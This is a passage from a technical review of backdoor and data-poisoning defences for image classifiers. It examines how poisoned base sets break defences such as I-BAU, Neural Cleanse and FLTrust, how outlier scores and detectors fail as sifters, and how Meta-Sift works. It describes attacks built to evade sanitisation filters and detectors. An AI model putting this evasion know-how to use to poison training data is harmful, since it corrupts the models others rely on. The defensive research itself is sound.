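The I-BAU result is also the easiest to check, because it is the only one of the five contamination experiments that Zeng and colleagues packaged for others to reproduce. The package, which runs in minutes, loads a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, repairs it with 1,000 clean images, and then repeats the repair with 8 poisoned images in the set.

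### MW-Net

Meta-Weight-Net (MW-Net) reweights training examples. A small network sets each example's weight using only its loss, which measures how badly the classifier currently fits the example's label. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, so the small network usually learns to give less weight as the loss rises. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) sets out the mathematics.

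The base set determines how the small network learns. For each training example $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in the classifier's parameters that increases the loss fastest. Let $G$ be the average of the same quantity over $m$ base examples:

$$a_i = G^{\top} g_i, \qquad G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j^{\text{base}}$$

If $a_i$ is positive, a training step that fits example $i$ better also improves results on the base set, and the small network shifts towards giving more weight to examples with that level of loss. If $a_i$ is negative, the network shifts towards giving them less weight.

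Wrong labels in the base set affect this process only through the average $G$. When 20 of 100 labels are wrong at random, their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, while the gradients from the 80 correct labels broadly agree. This would explain why MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit at 20 times the contamination rate that ruined the frequency detector. Its base set also had the same 20% noise rate as its training data, so a defender could have got an equally pure one by picking training examples at random.

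### Why "less than 1%" overstates the result

Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that the performance of the five defences "deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% poisoned points in the base set", but their table shows this only for I-BAU, at 0.8%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy at 20%. They could not have tested the claim for the frequency detector or MW-Net, because those base sets held 100 images and a single poisoned image is already 1%.

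Han and colleagues repeat the stronger version of the claim, stating that all five defences collapse when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned, and give this as one reason for developing SAGE.

The table does support a narrower claim, that three of the five defences lost most or all of their benefit at a contamination rate of 1% or less. That is still a serious problem for a defender. If 5% of a dataset is poisoned, a filter with no false positives has to catch about 85% of the poison just to reduce contamination to 0.8%, the rate at which I-BAU failed. How much more it would need to catch is unknown, because Zeng and colleagues did not publish results for I-BAU with, say, one or two poisoned images.

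### Base sets picked at random from poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues also tested drawing the base set at random from the poisoned training data, using more attacks than before. Two are versions of an earlier attack called Trojan, one with a watermark as its trigger and one with a small square. Two others have triggers designed to be hard to see. One limits the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$), and the other limits the number of altered pixels ($\ell_0$). Each cell gives the result with a clean base set, then with a random one.

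| Attack | Frequency detector: poison caught | Neural Cleanse: ASR | I-BAU: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.27% → 44.88% | 18.83% → 62.67% | 12.58% → 96.55% |
| Trojan watermark | 100% → 25.83% | 19.21% → 71.34% | 7.28% → 98.04% |
| Trojan square | 99.80% → 30.55% | 18.34% → 68.78% | 5.30% → 93.78% |
| $\ell_2$ invisible | 100% → 53.42% | 16.78% → 59.06% | 18.82% → 93.29% |
| $\ell_0$ invisible | 99.99% → 0.23% | 16.33% → 61.32% | 12.82% → 98.78% |

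With no defence, the attacks in the last two columns succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. A random base set therefore made I-BAU almost useless, while Neural Cleanse still cut the success rate by about a third. MNTD's AUC fell from 99.20% to 47.34% against BadNets and from 99.85% to 49.83% against an attack that blends a pattern into the image, which is no better than guessing. (Base sets selected with Meta-Sift, the sifting method from the same paper, brought these defences back to roughly the level they reached with clean data.)

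These results extend the earlier ones, because a random set of 1,000 contains about 50 poisoned examples at a poison ratio of 5%. I-BAU's attack success rate against BadNets was about 13% with no poison in the base set, 82% with 8 poisoned images and 97% with about 50. MNTD's AUC fell from over 99% to 63% with 10 poisoned digits and 47% with about 50. Three points give only a rough curve, but both defences got worse as the poison increased, and most of the decline came with the first 8 or 10 poisoned examples.

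The frequency detector shows the opposite pattern. It caught 44.88% of BadNets images with a random set, which would hold about five poisoned images, but only 3.11% with a set containing one planted poisoned image. Random sets that happened to be clean can't explain the difference, because a random set of 100 is almost never clean at this poison ratio.

More likely, the two experiments used somewhat different detectors. With clean base sets, one caught 99.95% of BadNets images and the other 89.27%, although the attack, the dataset and the size of the base set were nominally the same. The 2021 version, with its much larger training set, caught 90.50%. A detector that flags images more readily, or one trained for longer, could react differently to a poisoned example. With so small a training set, results may also depend heavily on which images are in it. At the same expected contamination,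 the detector caught between 0.23% and 53.42% of the poison, depending on the attack. Neither table gives the spread between runs. It seems safe to conclude that contamination seriously harms this detector, but not that one poisoned image generally reduces its detection rate to 3%.

A second oddity is that Neural Cleanse has an attack success rate of exactly 62.67% in both experiments, once with 30 planted images and once with a random base set. If the poison ratio was 5% in both, a random set would contain as few as 30 poisoned images only about once in 800 draws. The two rates could match by chance, but one result may appear in both tables. Until someone reruns the test, it is better to count them as one measurement.

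### Gaps in the experiment

The main table gives results for each defence at only one contamination level, and the levels range from 0.8% to 20%. Without results across a range of levels for each defence, a defender can't tell whether damage begins with the first poisoned example or at some threshold, and can't rank the defences by sensitivity. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU can be ranked against each other, however, because the one tested with less poison did worse.

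The choice of attacks is a more serious limit. Apart from the random label flips, every attack in these tests changes both the image and its label. None is a feature-only attack, which changes the image but keeps the correct label. Such an image might do less harm during retraining, because part of what the model learns from it is correct, or more harm, if its trigger is harder for the defence to reconstruct. Feature-only attacks are the most likely to get past an inspector who looks for wrong labels, so the tests leave out the poison that a defender has most reason to expect in the base set.

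The images are also all small. CIFAR-10 pictures and the traffic signs are 32 by 32 pixels, and the MNIST digits are 28 by 28, so a white square of a few pixels covers a much larger share of the image than it would in an ordinary photograph. None of the five experiments involved text.

### Noisy validation sets

Research on wrong labels offers the closest independent check, because several of its methods rely on a small trusted set, usually called a validation or meta set. Ghosh and Lan trained MW-Net on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, using 1,000 validation examples that were either clean or had the same kind and rate of label noise as the training data. The table shows accuracy with 40% label noise.

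| Dataset and noise | Clean validation set | Noisy validation set | Noisy set with a robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, spread over all classes | 90.35% | 88.80% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-100, spread over all classes | 70.39% | 62.95% | 70.76% |
| CIFAR-10, into two wrong classes | 87.04% | 87.92% | 85.38% |
| CIFAR-100, into two wrong classes | 57.38% | 56.46% | 57.41% |

On CIFAR-10, a validation set with a 40% noise rate lowered accuracy by less than two points. Zeng and colleagues saw a nine-point loss at a 20% noise rate, but their set had only 100 examples. Its small size is a likely reason, since random errors cancel better in a larger set, though the experiments also differed in other ways. On CIFAR-100, noise spread over all classes lowered accuracy by more than seven points.

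The last column comes from a simple change. Ghosh and Lan replaced the usual loss on the validation set with the mean absolute error, which has the property that its values for all $K$ possible labels of an image add up to a constant. Suppose each label is redrawn at random from all the classes with probability $\eta$. The expected gradient of the loss $\ell$ is then

$$(1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\nabla \ell(c) = (1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y)$$

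where $y$ is the true label. The sum disappears because the gradient of a constant is zero. Random noise therefore shortens the gradient but leaves its expected direction alone, and MW-Net needs only the direction.

An attacker's errors do not cancel like this. If every wrong label in the validation set favours one class, the second term no longer adds to a constant. Ghosh and Lan note that their guarantee does not cover labels that flip to a single fixed class. When they tested that case on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 88.69% with the robust loss and a noisy validation set, compared with 91.01% for ordinary MW-Net with a clean one. This kind of label flipping is still milder than a backdoor, which links the wrong label to a trigger that never appears in the clean test images.

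Ghosh and Lan's results also show that accuracy can hide the harm done by an impure validation set. They measured how well MW-Net's weights separated correct training labels from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of labels moved into two wrong classes, the AUC was 0.95 with a clean validation set and 0.25 with a noisy one. An AUC below 0.5 means that mislabelled examples tended to get more weight than correct ones, so a defender who used the noisy set's weights to find bad examples would have picked out mostly good ones. Yet accuracy was 90.67% with the noisy set and 90.28% with the clean one. The robust loss restored the AUC to 0.97.

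Some methods use no clean set. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Self-Taught On-the-Fly Meta Loss Rescaling* (2024) describes one that draws its validation examples from the noisy training data at every step. The method also applies the weights it is learning to these examples, to keep wrong labels from dominating. This suits errors that look like outliers to the model, but backdoor poison often doesn't look like one, because a model can learn a consistent trigger very quickly.

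Theory on this point is incomplete. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* proves that noisy validation sets are reliable for choosing between models, but the proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Backdoor poison breaks this assumption because whether an example is mislabelled also depends on whether it contains the trigger. For methods that learn weights, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effect of the validation set's quality and bias was not yet fully understood.

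### Root datasets in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send proposed updates to a central server. A malicious client can send a harmful update. With the method in *FLTrust* (2020), the server keeps a small clean "root dataset", 100 examples by default, and computes its own update $g_0$ from it. It then combines the clients' updates $g_i$ as follows:

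$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\dfrac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between $g_i$ and $g_0$, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if the angle between them is more than 90°. The formula gives no weight to updates that oppose the server's own and scales the rest to the same length, so a client can't gain influence by sending a huge update. On a version of MNIST, the method withstood attacks with up to 90% of the clients malicious.

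The root dataset determines which clients count, so poison in it could presumably steer the whole system. *FLTrust* acknowledges that its method may fail with a poisoned root dataset but does not test this. It suggests that a company can have its employees create and label 100 clean examples. It does test root datasets that contain too many examples from one class, with every example clean and correctly labelled. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

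| Share of the root dataset from one class | 10% (balanced) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| Attack designed for another defence (Trim) | 20% | 24% | 63% | 90% |
| Attack designed for *FLTrust* | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

The method tolerated a moderate imbalance and then failed abruptly. With 60% of the root dataset from one class, the model still worked well without an attack, so ordinary monitoring would have given little warning. The contrast was sharper on MNIST with data spread evenly over the clients, where the same imbalance raised the error from 4% to 5% without an attack and from 4% to 89% under one of the attacks. The backdoor attack, however, never succeeded more than 6% of the time on any of the six datasets, even with up to 80% of the root dataset from one class.

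*XFED* (2026), a later paper on attacks, includes a similar test on the Purchase dataset. A more biased root dataset again lowered accuracy without an attack and made *FLTrust* more vulnerable to one. This is another reason to keep a sifted base set balanced across classes.

### Cleaning sets with the wrong images, or some poison

Backdoor removal seems to depend on how closely the base set matches the original training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares leading removal methods across several kinds of clean set. The methods worked well with high-quality images from the same distribution as the training data and much worse with images from other distributions.

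Other uses of a reference set are less sensitive to its contents. *Defending the Edge* (2025) describes FeRA, a federated learning defence that examines the internal representations clients' models produce for a few reference images. In one test, 64 images from CIFAR-100, which show different objects, replaced the CIFAR-10 reference images. The backdoor then succeeded 3.64% of the time, compared with more than 90% without a defence, and accuracy was 84.47% rather than 87.26%. What the images show may matter little because FeRA only uses them to compare models with one another. A removal method instead trains the model on the reference images, so the model picks up whatever is unusual about them.

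However, retraining on a slightly poisoned set does not always fail. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) removes backdoors from the image model CLIP by deliberately disturbing the model and then restoring its accuracy through training on 250,000 captioned images. The method still removed backdoors effectively when a small amount of poisoned data remained among those images. This is an exception to the pattern Zeng and colleagues found with Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, though the cleaning set was 250 times larger and the type of model was different.

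Defences can also work with selected data in practice. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, existing removal methods succeeded in 23 cases when given guaranteed clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and in 25 when given a 10% sample of the poisoned dataset, from which CLIP had helped to separate a clean part. The second sample was twice as large before separation, so the extra data may have made up for some loss of purity.

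## Experiments that use outlier scores to pick clean data

An outlier detector scores every example in a dataset by how unusual it looks. A defender normally removes the highest scorers. To sift for clean data, the defender instead keeps the lowest scorers in each class, such as the 100 most ordinary-looking images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

A detector that catches 95% of the poison is still a bad sifter if the other 5% is at the bottom of the ranking, because the base set is taken from there. The detector also misses poison in the middle of the ranking, but that poison never reaches the base set. Zeng and colleagues tested five scores as sifters, none of which requires clean data.

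### Five scores against four attacks

Each attack targeted CIFAR-10's dog class. Targeted label flipping relabelled 1,000 cat images as dogs, and BadNets added 2,500 images with its trigger. Two feature-only attacks, Narcissus and Poison Frogs, each altered 10% of the dog images. Narcissus adds a faint pattern computed to push a model strongly towards the target class. Poison Frogs changes images until a model's internal features for them resemble those of one image that the attacker wants misclassified.

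The table gives the sifting precision among the 100 "dogs" that each score selected.

| Attack | Random choice | Distance to class mean | Distance to model-inverted centre | Spectral filtering | Early training loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | 83.3% | 92% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Narcissus | 90% | 90% | 0% | 94.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Poison Frogs | 90% | 90% | 72.7% | 87.0% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
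| BadNets | 66.7% | 63% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 70.3% |

No score beat random choice on all four attacks, but small differences mean little. At a 10% poison ratio, 100 dog images picked at random will include between 4 and 16 poisoned ones about 95% of the time. A precision of 87% is therefore effectively the same as 90%, but a precision of 0% is much worse than random choice.

These figures also overstate the contamination of the base sets, since the 900 images from the other classes were clean. The best result against BadNets left 24 poisoned images in 1,000, or 2.4%, and the best against Narcissus left 6. Zeng and colleagues compare the table with their finding that a base set of 97% purity already weakens a defence, but the 97% refers to the whole set. The scores still do not select clean enough data, because I-BAU lost most of its benefit with only 8 poisoned images in 1,000.

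### How a score can do worse than chance

Random selection carries over the dataset's share of poison. Selecting by an outlier score does worse than random selection when poisoned examples look more ordinary than clean ones on whatever the score measures. This can easily happen because clean data include many unusual examples, while many attackers change ordinary pictures only slightly or add something that makes them easier to classify. The five scores fail in different ways, which are clearest in the normalized corruption ratio (NCR), the selection's contamination rate divided by that of a random selection.

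The simplest score measures how far an image is, pixel by pixel, from the average image of its class. It relies on poison looking different in raw pixels. Triggers that cover the whole picture often do, and on CIFAR-10 the NCR was 18% for a blended-in pattern and 9% for a smooth one. The small BadNets sticker changes too few pixels to affect the score much, and Narcissus changes them too faintly. Their NCRs were 111% and 100%.

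Another version replaces the average image with one recovered from a model trained on the suspect data. Model inversion searches for an input that the model classifies as a dog with high confidence. If the poison has trained the model to associate a certain pattern with the label "dog", the recovered image will probably contain that pattern, and the poisoned dogs will lie closest to it. This would explain the 0% precision against Narcissus, where all 100 selected dogs were poisoned although 90% of the dogs in the dataset were clean. The same thing happened with traffic signs. But on the larger images of PubFig (a set of celebrity faces) and ImageNet, the score did better than random against Narcissus, with NCRs of 31% to 92%. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

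Spectral filtering, which other papers call spectral signatures, uses the model's internal features. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains the reasoning: a trigger gives poisoned examples a feature in common, so they line up with one another and create a direction in which the class varies unusually strongly. For an example with features $a_i$ in a class with average features $\bar a$, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) writes the score as

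$$s_i = \langle a_i - \bar a,\; v\rangle^2$$

where $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most. Suppose a share $p$ of the class is poisoned and the trigger shifts features by a distance $\Delta$ along $v$. The average then lies $p\Delta$ from the clean examples and $(1-p)\Delta$ from the poisoned ones, so poisoned examples score higher by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

This factor is 81 at a poison ratio of 10%, 4 at one third and 1 at one half, where the score stops working.

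This calculation assumes that $v$ points along the trigger's shift. The shift adds a variance of $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the class. If clean dogs vary more than that in some other way, say between puppies and adults, $v$ will point along that variation instead and the score will measure age. Lowering the poison ratio from 10% to 1% cuts the shift's variance to about a ninth, so rare poison is much harder to find. A feature-only attack may also produce no strong common shift. Against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, spectral filtering had an NCR of 167%, just outside the range expected by chance.

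Models learn many backdoors faster than they learn real classes, so the early training loss score treats a low loss in the first five epochs (passes through the data) as suspicious. The sifter then keeps the images with the highest loss. This fails badly when labels are wrong, because a frog labelled "truck" is hard to fit and so tends to have a high loss. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, the NCR was 451%, meaning that about 90% of the supposedly clean set was mislabelled.

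Models learn some backdoors slowly too. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared backdoors that have a single target class with all-to-all backdoors, which shift each class to the next one. Within ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the single-target backdoors reached an attack success rate close to 100%, while the success rate of the all-to-all backdoors lagged behind the model's accuracy on clean images. This fits the traffic-sign results well, where early loss had NCRs of 24% to 64% against four single-target backdoors and 272% to 325% against three all-to-all ones. But on CIFAR-10, early loss did better than random against two all-to-all backdoors, so learning speed can't fully explain the results.

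Self-influence estimates how much a training example affects the model's loss on that same example. An isolated wrong label should have a large effect, because the model can't learn it from other examples. One of 2,500 stickered images should have a small effect, because the model can learn the same association from the rest. But against random label flips, the NCR was between 108% and 115% on three datasets, which doesn't fit even the first prediction. The sign of the score may be the reason. Zeng and colleagues use the negative of the influence function's output as the outlier score, but do not say whether that output is positive or negative, and this determines which end of the ranking the sifter keeps.

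### Results on four datasets

The next table counts how many tests gave an NCR above 100%, which is worse than random.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB traffic signs | PubFig faces | Three ImageNet subsets | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class mean | 2 of 12 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 14 of 27 | 24 of 59 |
| Distance to inverted centre | 7 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 27 | 28 of 59 |
| Spectral filtering | 3 of 12 | 1 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 27 | 16 of 59 |
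| Early training loss | 6 of 12 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 10 of 27 | 25 of 59 |
| Self-influence | 7 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 4 of 9 | not run | 18 of 32 |

In total, 111 of 268 results were worse than random, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, about 15 of the 25 were clearly worse.

Only three selections contained no poison: those made by self-influence against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, and by spectral filtering against targeted label flipping on the traffic signs and Poison Frogs on one ImageNet subset. A defender could not have relied on any of these results. Spectral filtering had an NCR of 160% against targeted label flipping on PubFig and 130% against Poison Frogs on CIFAR-10. The choice of classes can matter even within one dataset. The distance to the class mean had an NCR of 5% against targeted label flipping on one ImageNet subset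 and 149% on another.

The published NCR of 733% for early loss against an all-to-all backdoor on CIFAR-10 can't be right, because the dataset was 20% poisoned and even an entirely poisoned selection would have an NCR of only 500%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 73% is close to the results for the other two all-to-all backdoors. Another table covers datasets that were 40% poisoned, where the maximum NCR is 250%. Four of its 60 results for these scores exceed that maximum, so the table is a poor guide to how well the scores work under heavy poisoning.

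The very bottom of the ranking may be cleaner than the first 100 images suggest. In a separate BadNets test, Zeng and colleagues found that the largest completely clean set ranged from 6 to 12 images per class, depending on the score used to select it. A random draw from a class that is one-third poisoned yields only two clean images on average before the first poisoned one. Spectral filtering reached 11 per class, or 15 with added random crops, flips and blurring. That would be enough for the frequency detector's 100-image base set, but a defender has no way of knowing when to stop selecting images.

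The computing costs differ enormously. On one graphics card, the distance to the class mean took 10 seconds for CIFAR-10 and early loss took 210. The other three scores need a fully trained model, which took 90 minutes. Self-influence then needed another five and a half hours, and Zeng and colleagues dropped it from the ImageNet tests for this reason. Spectral filtering added only 15 seconds, so it costs almost nothing if the defender has already trained the model and now wants to repair it. (Meta-Sift, their own method, took 500 seconds and selected no poison in any of these tests.)

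### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Most of the attacks above were not aimed at these scores, and attacks that are can do much more harm. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang treated the filter as a constraint and searched for the most harmful points that would still pass it. They also placed poisoned points near one another, so that each looked normal beside its neighbours. Adding a few per cent of poisoned data sharply raised the errors of a spam classifier and a film-review classifier despite filters based on distance, loss and nearest neighbours, although the same filters stopped attacks that were not designed to evade them.

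Later attackers did the same to detectors that look for separate groups in a model's features. The standard example is activation clustering, which splits the examples in each class into two groups by their final-layer features and flags the smaller group. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering* points out that the splitting algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the method needs an extra threshold to avoid flagging part of every class.

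SPECTRE is a stronger version of spectral filtering. It estimates the mean and spread of a class using a method that a minority of poisoned examples can't easily distort, then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equally large in every direction. Large natural differences within the class then no longer hide the trigger.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared these detectors in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Two of the attacks in the table, TaCT and Adap-Patch, suppress the separation between poisoned and clean features. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, first for CIFAR-10 and then for traffic signs.

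| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100%, 98.0% | 100%, 97.0% | 100%, 98.4% |
| Trojan | 18.0%, 97.9% | 0%, 98.7% | 100%, 100% |
| TaCT | 25.3%, 98.7% | 0%, 99.5% | 100%, 0% |
| Adap-Patch | 1.1%, 64.7% | 0%, 0% | 77.8%, 0% |

SPECTRE seems to nearly solve the problem on CIFAR-10, but on the traffic signs it caught none of TaCT's poisoned samples, while the two older methods caught nearly all of them. Spectral signatures did well there partly because it removed 25% to 38% of the clean data, which is acceptable when picking a base set.

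An attacker can also defeat these detectors by choosing which images to poison. Han and colleagues tested Wicked Oddities, which uses a familiar trigger but adds it to the target-class images where it will be most effective. With the BadNets trigger, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 89% after activation clustering and 90% after SPECTRE. In contrast, activation clustering cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 4%, and SPECTRE cut it to 12%.

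### Deep k-NN and EPIC

Deep k-NN compares each example with its nearest neighbours in feature space and flags the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. EPIC groups examples by their gradients and drops the isolated ones. Han and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The NCR of the remaining data can be calculated from their removal counts.

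| Attack | Deep k-NN: images removed (poisoned) | NCR of the rest | EPIC: images removed (poisoned) | NCR of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (Poison Frogs) | 273 (85) | 83% | 9,190 (454) | 11% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 363 (176) | 65% | 9,237 (481) | 5% |
| Gradient Matching | 225 (39) | 93% | 20,174 (60) | 148% |

Deep k-NN removed too little to make much difference to purity. EPIC's results were excellent against two attacks, but, as mentioned earlier, it left the data slightly dirtier against Gradient Matching. This is probably because Gradient Matching makes the gradients of poisoned images point in the direction the attacker needs, so the poison is less isolated in gradient space than many clean images. The attack may not be the only cause, because the model was trained from scratch in the Gradient Matching experiment and from a pretrained model in the other two.

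### The 2025 and 2026 comparisons

Newer detectors still show this unevenness. Yang and colleagues ran eight of them in 30 tests, covering twelve attacks and three image datasets. The last column of the table shows the number of tests in which a detector flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones, so that removing the flagged images would increase the poisoned share of the data.

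| Detector | What it examines | Average poison caught: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Tests that left the data dirtier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Changes in prediction when parts of the model are switched off | 74%, 55%, 53% | 6 |
| SCAn | Variation within each class | 40%, 66%, 66% | 0 |
| Beatrix | Relations between features | 81%, 37%, 54% | 4 |
| FLARE | Abnormal features in every layer | 41%, 53%, 33% | 16 |
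| AGPD | Gradients of the model's activations | 71%, 43%, 64% | 10 |
| Confusion Training | What a model still fits after training on wrong labels | 80%, 62%, 87% | 6 |
| SPECTRE | Rescaled features | 86%, 66%, 66% | 0 |
| SAM-Beatrix | As Beatrix, after training that amplifies backdoor features | 83%, 69%, 78% | 0 |

The increase in contamination was often tiny, but not against SSBA, an attack that gives every image its own invisible trigger. FLARE caught 0.9% of the SSBA poison and flagged 50% of the clean images, so a dataset that began 5% poisoned would end up 9.4% poisoned. Han and colleagues found that FLARE reduced the success of four attacks to between 5% and 10%, but classifiers trained on the remaining data were only 46% to 55% accurate.

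Six of these detectors also used 30 known clean images per class, so they can't supply a defender's first base set. Only FLARE and SPECTRE work without clean images, and Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the attacked class and the number of poisoned images. Even with this information, SPECTRE caught only 54% of the poison from WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, on CIFAR-10. Removing that share lowers a 5% poison ratio to about 2.4% by the contamination formula, or about 24 poisoned images in a random 1,000.

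In *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their own experiments also used CIFAR-100, which is harder. After spectral signatures had filtered the CIFAR-100 data, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.5% and 95% at 20%. They ran every defence with its default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

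Even detectors built to find subtle attacks have difficulty finding very small amounts of poison. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a feature-only attack that uses 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector for this type of attack, gave clean images such a wide range of scores that the 20 poisoned images did not stand out.

Filters have also performed poorly outside ordinary image datasets. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) applied six defences to poisoned malware data, including spectral signatures, a loss filter and a distance filter like the one Steinhardt and colleagues analysed. None consistently stopped the attack, because the poisoned files were valid programs with nearly normal features. In *CatBack* (2025), which studies tabular data, spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of cases. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested three existing filters on 19 poisoned multimodal datasets,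 where they caught on average 47%, 37% and 7% of the poison.

Clustering did much better on recordings of spoken commands. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), it removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never removed more than 8% of the clean recordings. In one test, it removed 99% of the poison but left 54 poisoned recordings, and in the same experiments a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate jump.

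## Meta-Sift: selecting clean data by splitting the dataset

Each outlier score relies on one assumption about poison, such as that it lies far from the class average or that models learn it quickly. Zeng and colleagues based Meta-Sift on the broader assumption that a model trained only on the clean part of a dataset should have a high loss on the poisoned part, because the poison has wrong labels, unfamiliar features or both. For example, a model trained only on clean street signs should have a high loss on a stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. The defender doesn't know which part is clean, so Meta-Sift looks for the split at which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other.

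This reasoning is weakest for attacks that alter only the features and leave the labels correct. A faintly altered image of a dog labelled "dog" still looks like a dog, so a model trained on clean images may classify it correctly with only a slightly higher loss.

### The objective

Let $D$ be the dataset and $D_k$ the examples in it with label $k$, where $k$ runs from 1 to $K$. A split puts some examples from each class, $B_k$, into a training part and holds out the rest, $D_k \setminus B_k$. The training part as a whole is $\mathcal{B} = B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_K$, and the held-out part is $D \setminus \mathcal{B}$. Meta-Sift looks for the split with the highest held-out loss $H$:

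$$\max_{\mathcal{B}} \; H(\mathcal{B}), \qquad H(\mathcal{B}) = \sum_{z \in D \setminus \mathcal{B}} L(\theta_{\mathcal{B}}, z)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \theta_{\mathcal{B}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}} L(\theta, z)$$

$$\text{with} \quad |B_1| = \dots = |B_K| \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{B}| \ge (1-\varepsilon)|D|$$

Here $z$ is a labelled example, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $L(\theta, z)$ is the model's loss on that example. $\theta_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the parameters learned by training on $\mathcal{B}$. The problem is "bilevel" because one optimisation contains another, since scoring a split requires first training a model on it.

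The two constraints keep the training part large and balanced across classes. $\varepsilon$ is the highest poison ratio the defender thinks possible. Zeng and colleagues set it to 0.5, which reflects the assumption that poison is a minority. Without a minimum size, the method could just as well train on the poison and hold out the clean data.

### An example with ten data points

Suppose each example is a number with a label, A or B. Clean examples of A lie around 2 and clean examples of B around 8. An attacker has put one wrongly labelled example into each class.

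| Label | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 8 |
| B | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 2 |

The model learns the average for each label, and its loss on an example is the squared distance from that label's average. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the training part must contain at least eight examples, so a split can hold out one example of each label. There are 25 such splits.

Holding out the poisoned 8 leaves A with an average of 2, and the loss on the 8 is $(8-2)^2 = 36$. The loss on label B's poisoned example is also 36, so holding out both gives a score of 72. Holding out the clean 1 and the clean 9 instead leaves the poison in the training part, which shifts the averages to 3.75 and 6.25. That split scores 15.1, the highest score possible with both poisoned examples in the training part. With only one of them held out, the highest possible score is 43.6. The highest-scoring split is therefore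 the one with a clean training part.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, a split can hold out two examples of each label. The best split then scores 83.8 and selects no poisoned examples, but it also holds out the clean 3 and the clean 7 unnecessarily.

Subtler poison is harder to separate from clean data. Suppose the clean examples of A are 1, 2, 3 and an outlier, 8, and the poisoned example is a 4. With one example held out, the loss is 30.25 for the clean 8 and 0.25 for the poisoned 4, so the split holds out the 8 and leaves the 4 in the training part. Even so, the 2 and the 3 are closest to the average of the training part, so a defender who needs only two examples gets clean ones. Meta-Sift likewise ranks the examples and selects only the highest-ranked.

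### From splits to weights

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it has about $2^{50{,}000}$ possible splits, far too many to train a model on each. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each image with a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the image is fully in the training part and 0 means it is fully held out. Gradient methods can adjust these weights gradually.

That would still leave 50,000 weights to adjust, so a small neural network with 100 nodes computes them. Its only input is the classifier's current loss on an image. Writing $\mathcal{S}$ for this network, $\psi$ for its parameters and $L_i(\theta)$ for the classifier's loss on image $i$, the problem becomes

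$$\psi^* = \arg\max_{\psi} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \bigl(1 - \mathcal{S}(L_i(\theta^*(\psi)); \psi)\bigr)\, L_i(\theta^*(\psi))$$

$$\text{where} \quad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathcal{S}(L_i(\theta); \psi)\, L_i(\theta)$$

An image with a weight of 0.9 counts nine-tenths towards training and one-tenth towards the held-out loss. MW-Net also uses a small network to turn losses into weights, but it needs a clean base set to learn which losses should get a high weight. Meta-Sift learns this from the held-out loss instead.

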